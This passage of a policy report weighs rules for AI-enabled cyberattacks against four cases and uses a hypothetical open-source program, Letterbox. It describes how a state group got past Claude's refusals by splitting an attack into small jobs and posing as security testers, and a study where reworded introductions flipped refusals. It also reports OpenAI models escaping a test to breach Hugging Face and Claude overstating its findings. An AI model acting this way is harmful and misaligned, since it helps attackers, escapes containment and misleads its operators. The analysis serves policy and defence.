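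| US copyright exemption (October 2024) | Lets researchers bypass software locks to find security flaws, but doesn't extend to testing AI for bias and other harmful output | Runs until October 2027 |
| Safe harbours for AI research | A company promises not to sue or ban researchers who follow its rules | Voluntary |
| Reform of the UK Computer Misuse Act | Would give researchers a defence against a charge of unauthorised access | The security minister backed it in December 2025, but it needs an act of Parliament |

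The Justice Department's policy protects someone who tests for a flaw in a way designed to avoid harm and uses the result mainly to improve security, but not someone who finds a flaw and demands money for keeping quiet. Suppose a researcher notices the Letterbox flaw and, without permission, checks whether a clinic's server has it by fetching one harmless file. Federal prosecutors should not charge the researcher, but the clinic could sue and a state prosecutor could bring charges. Researchers don't need this protection to test a copy of Letterbox on their own machines.

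AI agents make a security researcher's good faith harder to judge. If a researcher's agent is testing one clinic's systems and also opens patient records at another clinic, the researcher may have meant well but run the test carelessly. Prosecutors could ask whether the researcher limited the agent to named systems and watched what it did.

The copyright ruling concerned a law against bypassing the digital locks on copyrighted works. Researchers wanted the law's security exemption to cover AI red-teaming for problems such as discrimination. The Copyright Office recommended against this, largely because the obstacles the researchers described came from account bans and companies' terms of use, not from the law. The ruling left researchers dependent on the companies whose models they test, though it didn't make such testing illegal.

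In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed that AI companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts. Independent reviewers could help decide who qualifies. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug-bounty programmes, published a standard promise of this kind for companies to adopt. After the June dispute, Anthropic opened a channel on HackerOne for reports of hacking-related jailbreaks in Fable 5. These promises bind only the companies that make them, so researchers could still face prosecution or lawsuits from third parties.

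Britain's 1990 hacking law has no defence for security research. The minister, Dan Jarvis, proposed to protect researchers who find and report flaws within set limits. Portugal has already adopted a defence, but the researcher must report the flaw promptly, take no more data than necessary and seek no profit beyond ordinary pay. A defence with these conditions would protect the person who fetched one file from the clinic but not one who copied the patient records to prove a point.

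### Maintainers and their reports

For open-source maintainers, the problem is that AI has made flaw reports much easier to write than to check. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) found that leading models wrongly flagged 15% to 46% of sound code samples. The paper promotes a specialised model that wrongly flagged 9.7%, so its comparison may not be neutral. Even that lower rate produces many false alarms in a large program, each of which somebody has to read.

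Suppose ten strangers use a model to look for flaws in Letterbox and send eight reports each. If a report takes an hour to check and the two volunteers have ten hours a week between them, they need eight weeks to read all 80. From January, Anthropic will publish serious flaws after 30 days, so a real flaw near the bottom of the pile could become public before the volunteers have read the report, let alone written the fix.

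Restrictions on models can leave maintainers with more unverified reports. According to Antipov, Chris Anley of the security firm NCC Group says it is hard to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. The faulty code may be impossible to reach, or the flaw may matter only in a rare configuration. If safeguards stop the finder from writing an exploit, the finder may report the flaw without knowing whether it is dangerous. A rule that let finders test flaws on an isolated copy of the software, and expected them to attach the result and a proposed fix, would shift most of the work from maintainers back to finders.

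Europe's Cyber Resilience Act mostly exempts volunteers because it applies to products supplied as part of a commercial activity. Contributing code does not count as commercial activity, nor does accepting donations without seeking a profit. But if Letterbox's volunteers began selling support to clinics at a profit, they could become manufacturers under the Act, with the full set of duties, most of which apply from December 2027.

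The Act places lighter duties on open-source software stewards, which are organisations such as foundations that give sustained support to projects meant for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with regulators and report actively exploited flaws in software they help develop, but regulators can't fine them for violations. A company that finds a flaw in an open-source component it uses must tell the maintainer and share any fix it has written. Maintainers will therefore receive more reports, some of which will include a fix.

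### Duties that publishers can't meet

Many defenders learned their trade from public tools. IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* describes how one researcher would publish an attack technique, another would build a tool for it and a third would work out how to detect it. Its examples include Nmap, which maps networks, and BloodHound, which shows how an intruder could move from one account to another. IBM suspects that researchers are slowly becoming less willing to share everything, now that AI models can be trained on it.

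Badly designed duties would speed up that retreat. The author of a free tool can describe its dangers and ship it with safe settings, but can't verify the identity of everyone who downloads it. Happe and colleagues suggest following biology, where review boards assess some dangerous research before publication. A university could review an agent capable of sabotaging a power grid in this way. Two volunteers writing a tool have no such board, and delaying the release of an ordinary scanner would bring little benefit.

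Publishers of open-weight models have a similar difficulty with incident reports, because their models run on other people's machines and they usually learn of an attack only when someone tells them. A law can reasonably require them to report what they know, but penalising them for failing to monitor strangers' computers would be pointless. They can, however, test a model's hacking ability before publishing it, and a company able to train a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro can afford to do so.

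### Exemptions and how attackers would abuse them

Exempting vetted users could remove most of the harm in the earlier example. Suppose these users send 80% of the wrongly blocked requests, and attackers send 2% of the malicious requests from vetted accounts. Wrong blocks would fall from 49,950 to 9,990, and blocked malicious requests from 990 to about 970. The roughly 20 additional malicious requests that get through might do disproportionate damage, since an attacker who can steal or obtain a vetted account is probably more capable than most. Short-lived access and closer monitoring of these accounts would reduce that risk.

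Developers could also exempt people who work on their own software. The engineer who couldn't finish a one-line repair could prove control of the product by placing a code in its private repository. This proof is weak for open-source software, because anyone can copy Letterbox into their own repository and claim to maintain it, so the developer would have to check for control of the official project instead. Even that check can fail. In 2024 engineers discovered that somebody had spent more than two years earning the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, and then hidden a back door in it.

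An exemption for incident response would let a model read and explain real attack commands. An attacker could present failing malware as evidence and ask why it doesn't work, so the model should explain what the code does but not fix it. The system should also treat text inside a submitted file as evidence, not as a request, so that a planted sentence about nuclear weapons can't make the model refuse to analyze the file.

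Whether a model refuses a security request shouldn't depend much on how users describe themselves. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models twice, with different introductions, to search cloud storage for passwords, download them and erase the logs. The models refused when the introduction was openly malicious and complied when it wasn't. Linder and colleagues would judge the task itself by how much of an attack it completes, how much harm and expertise it involves, how much it helps defenders and how often legitimate users ask for it. An attacker could still split a job into harmless-looking pieces, so developers would have to look at a user's requests together.

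An exemption from licensing and monitoring duties could cover any publisher who gives a tool away and doesn't adapt or advertise it for crime. A company might try to qualify by releasing a free version and charging for the parts that make it work. The Cyber Resilience Act's commercial test is a useful precedent because it depends on how a publisher makes money as well as on the price of the download. The most capable open-weight models should still be tested before release, even if they are free.

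## What each rule would have done in four recent cases

This section applies rules on each of the five targets to four recent cases. In 2025, a state-backed group used Anthropic's coding agent to spy on companies and governments. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards on Fable 5, and the Commerce Department forced the model offline. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face. That autumn, many attackers used free AI hacking tools.

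### Spying through a coding agent

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude Code to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

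The group had built a harness around Claude Code. An operator entered a target, and the harness split the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or trying a password, and gave them to separate copies of the model. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, but this story worked long enough to start the campaign.

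In one example, Claude took 1 to 4 hours to scan a target's systems, find a server that an outsider could trick into sending requests to other machines, and write and test an exploit. The operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reading the results and approving the attack. Claude took another 2 to 6 hours to steal a database and sort its contents by their value to a spy, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes approving what to take.

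Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the pace and volume of requests, which at times reached several a second, much faster than a person could type. But the percentage measures effort, and the operators still made the most important decisions. They chose the targets and had to approve the move from scanning to attacking, the use of stolen passwords and the final theft of data.

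The group relied almost entirely on ordinary open-source testing programs, such as network scanners and password crackers, and its own code mostly connected them to the model. Claude exaggerated its findings, claimed to have passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. That obstacle was much smaller by December 2026, judging by GPT-6.2 Astra's break-ins on AISI's test network.

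Over ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, closed the accounts it found, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It told the public in November. Outsiders can't check much of what it reported, because Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as internet addresses, that defenders usually share after an attack.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

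A year later, attackers no longer had to build a harness. In July 2026 a developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a free AI tool for penetration testing. As Cox explains in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (2026), the user connects a model from any company, and ARTEX creates agents that specialise in different parts of an attack. Attackers were using it by August, according to an FBI alert reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026). The FBI links ARTEX to attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people.

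The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) describes two campaigns by groups linked to China. In one, agents tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organisations after a compromise at ConnectWise, a software supplier. In several cases the attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. In the other, the attackers targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, and planted malware at nine, a success rate below 5% that can still be worthwhile when agents do most of the work.

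Nobody has a good count of such attacks. Britain's NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September but gave no figure. In the United States, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" incidents, without separating attempts from break-ins. Japan has the best numbers. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) reports that businesses notified the privacy regulator of 830 cases of unauthorised access in the first half of October, compared with 303 in all of September and 1,256 in the previous fiscal year. That is about 52 a day, up from 10 a day in September.

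These numbers cover all unauthorised access, with or without AI. *Double Trouble* (2026) says AI tools powered many of the attacks, but it's unclear how many. One break-in at a shared supplier can also lead to reports from many customers, so the number of separate attacks may have risen less than the number of reports.

The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses that attackers were exploiting. According to Martin, it said that AI tools search more exhaustively than people and can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) similarly describes attacks that combine several minor configuration mistakes to take control of a system. ("Super intelligence" is the bureau's term for AI under a presidential order, as Skinner notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks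 targeting U.S. government* (2026).)

Good security practice would prevent nearly everything the NCSC has seen. The agents also generate a lot of conspicuous network activity, which helps defenders notice them, though future tools may be harder to spot. But the finding shows only that the usual precautions work. Organisations have had the same advice for years, and Letterbox's clinics have nobody to act on it.

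### The rules applied to the cases

The ratings in the table are for a strong but workable version of each rule, often stricter than the laws now in force. "Slowed" means fewer or later break-ins, "revealed" means someone able to act would have learned of the danger sooner, and "missed" means the rule would have made little or no difference. The last two rows cover proposals to regulate AI companies as a whole, or the people who make and run vulnerable software.

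| Rule | 2025 espionage | Autumn 2026 attacks | Fable 5 jailbreak | Hugging Face intrusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on computing power | Missed | Slowed at most | Missed | Missed |
| Tests before release, with power to block | Missed | Missed | Perhaps revealed | Missed |
| Safeguards and vetted access | Slowed and revealed | Mostly missed | Slowed | Missed |
| Incident reports by AI developers | Revealed | Missed | Revealed | Revealed, perhaps in time to prevent it |
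| Reporting and fixing flaws | Slowed at most | Slowed | Missed | Perhaps slowed |
| Controls on hacking tools | Missed | Slowed at most | Missed | Missed |
| Controls on the exploit trade | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Rules on AI companies as a whole | Revealed | Missed | Revealed | Perhaps prevented |
| Duties on software makers and operators | Slowed | Mostly prevented, if everyone complied | Missed | Perhaps slowed |

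Safeguards worked best against the espionage campaign because the model ran on Anthropic's servers, where the company could monitor its use and close accounts. Vetting users might have done more. Anthropic now asks penetration testers for evidence of their work, so claiming to work for a security firm would no longer be enough, although a state could set up a real firm as a front.

Tests before release would have missed both sets of attacks, because the attackers didn't need an exceptional model. No model finished AISI's 32-step network test until April 2026, so a threshold set at finishing it would have cleared the Claude model that the spies used. In the autumn, the FBI found that attackers' copies of ARTEX most often ran on DeepSeek's cheap Flash models. Even the more capable DeepSeek V4-Pro hadn't got far in that test. A threshold low enough to cover these models would cover a large share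 of the models on the market.

The evidence against relying on tool controls is also strong. Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX from GitHub on October 8, after reports of abuse. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that 8,427 ARTEX control panels were visible on the internet between June and late November, about 90% of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belong to researchers, and one user can appear at several addresses. Lake's *ARTEX* (2026) found 1,465 computers running exposed copies in early November. But neither number suggests the withdrawal stopped the tool from spreading. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that independent copies of CyberStrikeAI, another abused tool, also remained available after the company ThreatBook discontinued it. Both withdrawals were voluntary,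 but a legal ban would have had the same difficulty removing copies. It could still affect sellers of paid versions, such as ARTEX PRO.

Incident reports can't cover copies of DeepSeek's models that run on other people's machines. California's law wouldn't have covered the espionage campaign even if it had been in force, because people supervised the model. Anthropic contacted the authorities anyway, so a legal duty to report would mainly have made the timing depend less on the company.

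These four cases can't establish the value of every rule. None of them is known to have involved a purchased exploit, so they don't test controls on exploit sales, which matter most in the spyware market. They also leave out any attacks that a rule prevented.

### Familiar attacks at a new speed

The R Street Institute, which opposes tiered access to frontier models, sees AI-enabled attacks as faster versions of familiar attacks. The espionage campaign and the autumn attacks largely support this view. The attackers in both used well-known techniques, and the rules on models that R Street opposes would have had little effect on the autumn attacks. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC also expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

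But a faster attack can defeat a defence that used to work. A security team that reviews its alerts once a day has a one in eight chance of doing so during a three-hour attack, but will almost certainly do so during one that takes a day or more. The FBI therefore recommends that systems cancel stolen passwords and isolate affected machines automatically, and that people review these actions afterwards. Few small organisations can set this up themselves, so their software suppliers would have to build it in.

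R Street's view also fits the newest models less well. In December the NCSC published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, only a week after saying that attackers' tools gave them no new capability. The two statements are compatible, since the earlier one described past attacks, often with cheap models, and the later one concerns frontier models. The Hugging Face intrusion doesn't fit the familiar pattern at all, because nobody had asked the models to attack the company.

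### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) proposes regulating the large companies that develop frontier models instead of individual models. The rules could apply to companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research. These companies would have duties that cover their conduct as a whole, including their security, internal experiments and handling of risk. Bank supervisors similarly examine how a bank manages its risks rather than approving each loan.

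One argument for this approach is that training computation has become a worse guide to a model's abilities, as the gains from post-training show. Another is that much of the danger arises before a model is named or scheduled for release. The Hugging Face intrusion is the best example. A supervisor who could inspect OpenAI's test environments might have found that they weren't properly isolated, or asked why agents were reaching the internet in May. Supervision would also have suited the espionage campaign, because a supervisor could require a developer to look for misuse and share its findings.

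Company rules would have been weakest against the autumn attacks. Autumn-27 was far too small to meet any spending threshold, and American supervisors have little power over DeepSeek. A small company could also fine-tune an open-weight model for hacking while spending very little. Company rules therefore suit risks from frontier developers, but other measures are needed for tools and models already in circulation.

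California's SB 53 is partly a company rule, because its heaviest duties depend on annual revenue as well as on training computation. Using both tests can keep those duties off rich companies that train no dangerous models and small laboratories that have done one large training run.

### Making software makers pay

Others would put more of the burden on companies that sell insecure software. They argue that a software maker pays for security testing, but its customers suffer most of the harm when it tests too little, so making it liable for that harm would give it a reason to test more.

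Suppose a company sold Letterbox to 300 clinics, and that a break-in would cost each clinic $10,000, or $3 million in all. A review that would certainly find the missing check costs $40,000. If *q* is the chance that attackers otherwise exploit the flaw, and *s* is the share of the harm that the company has to pay for, the review saves the company money when

*s* × *q* × $3,000,000 > $40,000.

If the chance of attack is 5%, the review pays for itself only if the company bears at least 27% of the harm. If AI raises the chance to 50%, the company needs to bear only about 3%. So as attackers get better at finding flaws, liability for even a small share of the harm can be enough to change what a company does.

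Europe has gone furthest. Its new Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, expressly treats software as a product. A maker can be liable for a defect it could have fixed with an update, and it can't reduce what it owes by blaming the hacker. But only individuals can claim, so the clinics couldn't recover their costs. Claims are also limited to certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damaged property and the loss of personal data. A patient whose letters leaked couldn't claim for the loss of privacy alone, though data protection law might help.

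From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, use secure default settings and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. These requirements don't depend on lawsuits. In the United States, the Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy proposed making software companies liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions, but Congress did not pass such a law during Biden's term.

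These duties address the autumn attacks better than any rule on AI does, though they don't cover everything. A forgotten key or an unprotected login page may be the customer's mistake, but some makers could prevent it with safer defaults. The FBI, for instance, advises organisations to turn off a simple form of login for publishing software where they don't need it, and a maker could ship the product with it off. Other weaknesses depend on the organisations that run the software and how much they spend. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. A liability law also wouldn't help quickly, because it mostly wouldn't cover the old software that many of these organisations still use.

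Free software is the hardest case. Like the Cyber Resilience Act, the new directive exempts volunteers, so the real Letterbox would have no liable maker. Making its two volunteers liable would more likely end the project than improve it. A company that builds Letterbox into a paid product can take on that liability instead, and can afford to send a fix back to the volunteers.

### Control before release

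Supporters of licensing, which some bills in Congress would introduce, argue that only controls applied before release can work in time. Licensing wouldn't clearly have prevented the event in any of the four cases. The models behind the two sets of attacks would probably have received licences, and an American licensing rule wouldn't have bound DeepSeek anyway. Fable 5 would probably have received one too, since government testers found even its original safeguards extraordinarily strong. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face breach, so that model wouldn't have needed a licence for release.

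Supporters can fairly reply that they worry about stronger models than these. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new networks, and nobody can recall its weights. If an open model could reliably find and exploit zero-days in well-defended systems, a government that waited for evidence of attacks would act too late. This is a good argument for a power to delay the most capable open models, though that power would depend heavily on China, whose developers release the best ones. It is a weaker argument for licensing every frontier model that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can still change the safeguards or withdraw the model after release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

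A licence could also cover training and internal use. The SAFE AI Act, for example, would require tests before internal deployment. Such a licence might have helped at OpenAI if the regulator had checked how well the test network was isolated as well as inspecting the model. The benefit would then come from supervising the company, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose.

### Rules that help or hinder each other

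Some rules work much better together. By testing models before release, a government can learn which ones can find serious flaws and arrange early access for defenders. Early access is useful only if the flaws defenders find get fixed, which depends on the rules for reporting flaws. Suppose vetted defenders get a model 90 days before everyone else and find the Letterbox flaw on day 14. If the volunteers need 30 days to write a fix, it is ready on day 44, and the clinics have 46 days to install it before the model's public release. With only 30 days of early access, the public would get the model two weeks before the fix was ready.

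Chip controls can add to this time if they delay the open-weight model that eventually matches the restricted one. A regulator can use training thresholds to decide which new models to test first. Incident reports can show whether those tests are safe to run. If OpenAI had reported in May that its agents were reaching the internet, other developers could have checked their own test networks before July.

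Other combinations of rules work against each other. Strict safeguards on hosted models may push attackers towards open ones, where nobody can watch them. The espionage group used Claude in 2025 and Anthropic caught it, while the typical ARTEX user in 2026 ran a DeepSeek model. Safeguards may not be the main reason for the difference, because the FBI says attackers also chose DeepSeek for its abilities and low price. But Saxe's preference for monitoring customers over refusing their requests makes sense for tasks that any open model can do.

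Controls on tools and exploits can also slow the repair of flaws, as can letting an intelligence agency exploit the flaws companies report to it.

Liability can also discourage companies from looking for flaws. If a company pays more for a flaw it knew about than for one it missed, it may prefer not to use a model to search its own code. Lawmakers can avoid this by holding companies responsible for flaws that a reasonable search would have found, and by reducing the penalty for companies that search and fix promptly. What counts as a reasonable search will change as models get cheaper. If a $50 scan would have found Letterbox's missing check, a company that sold the program without running that scan would have little excuse.
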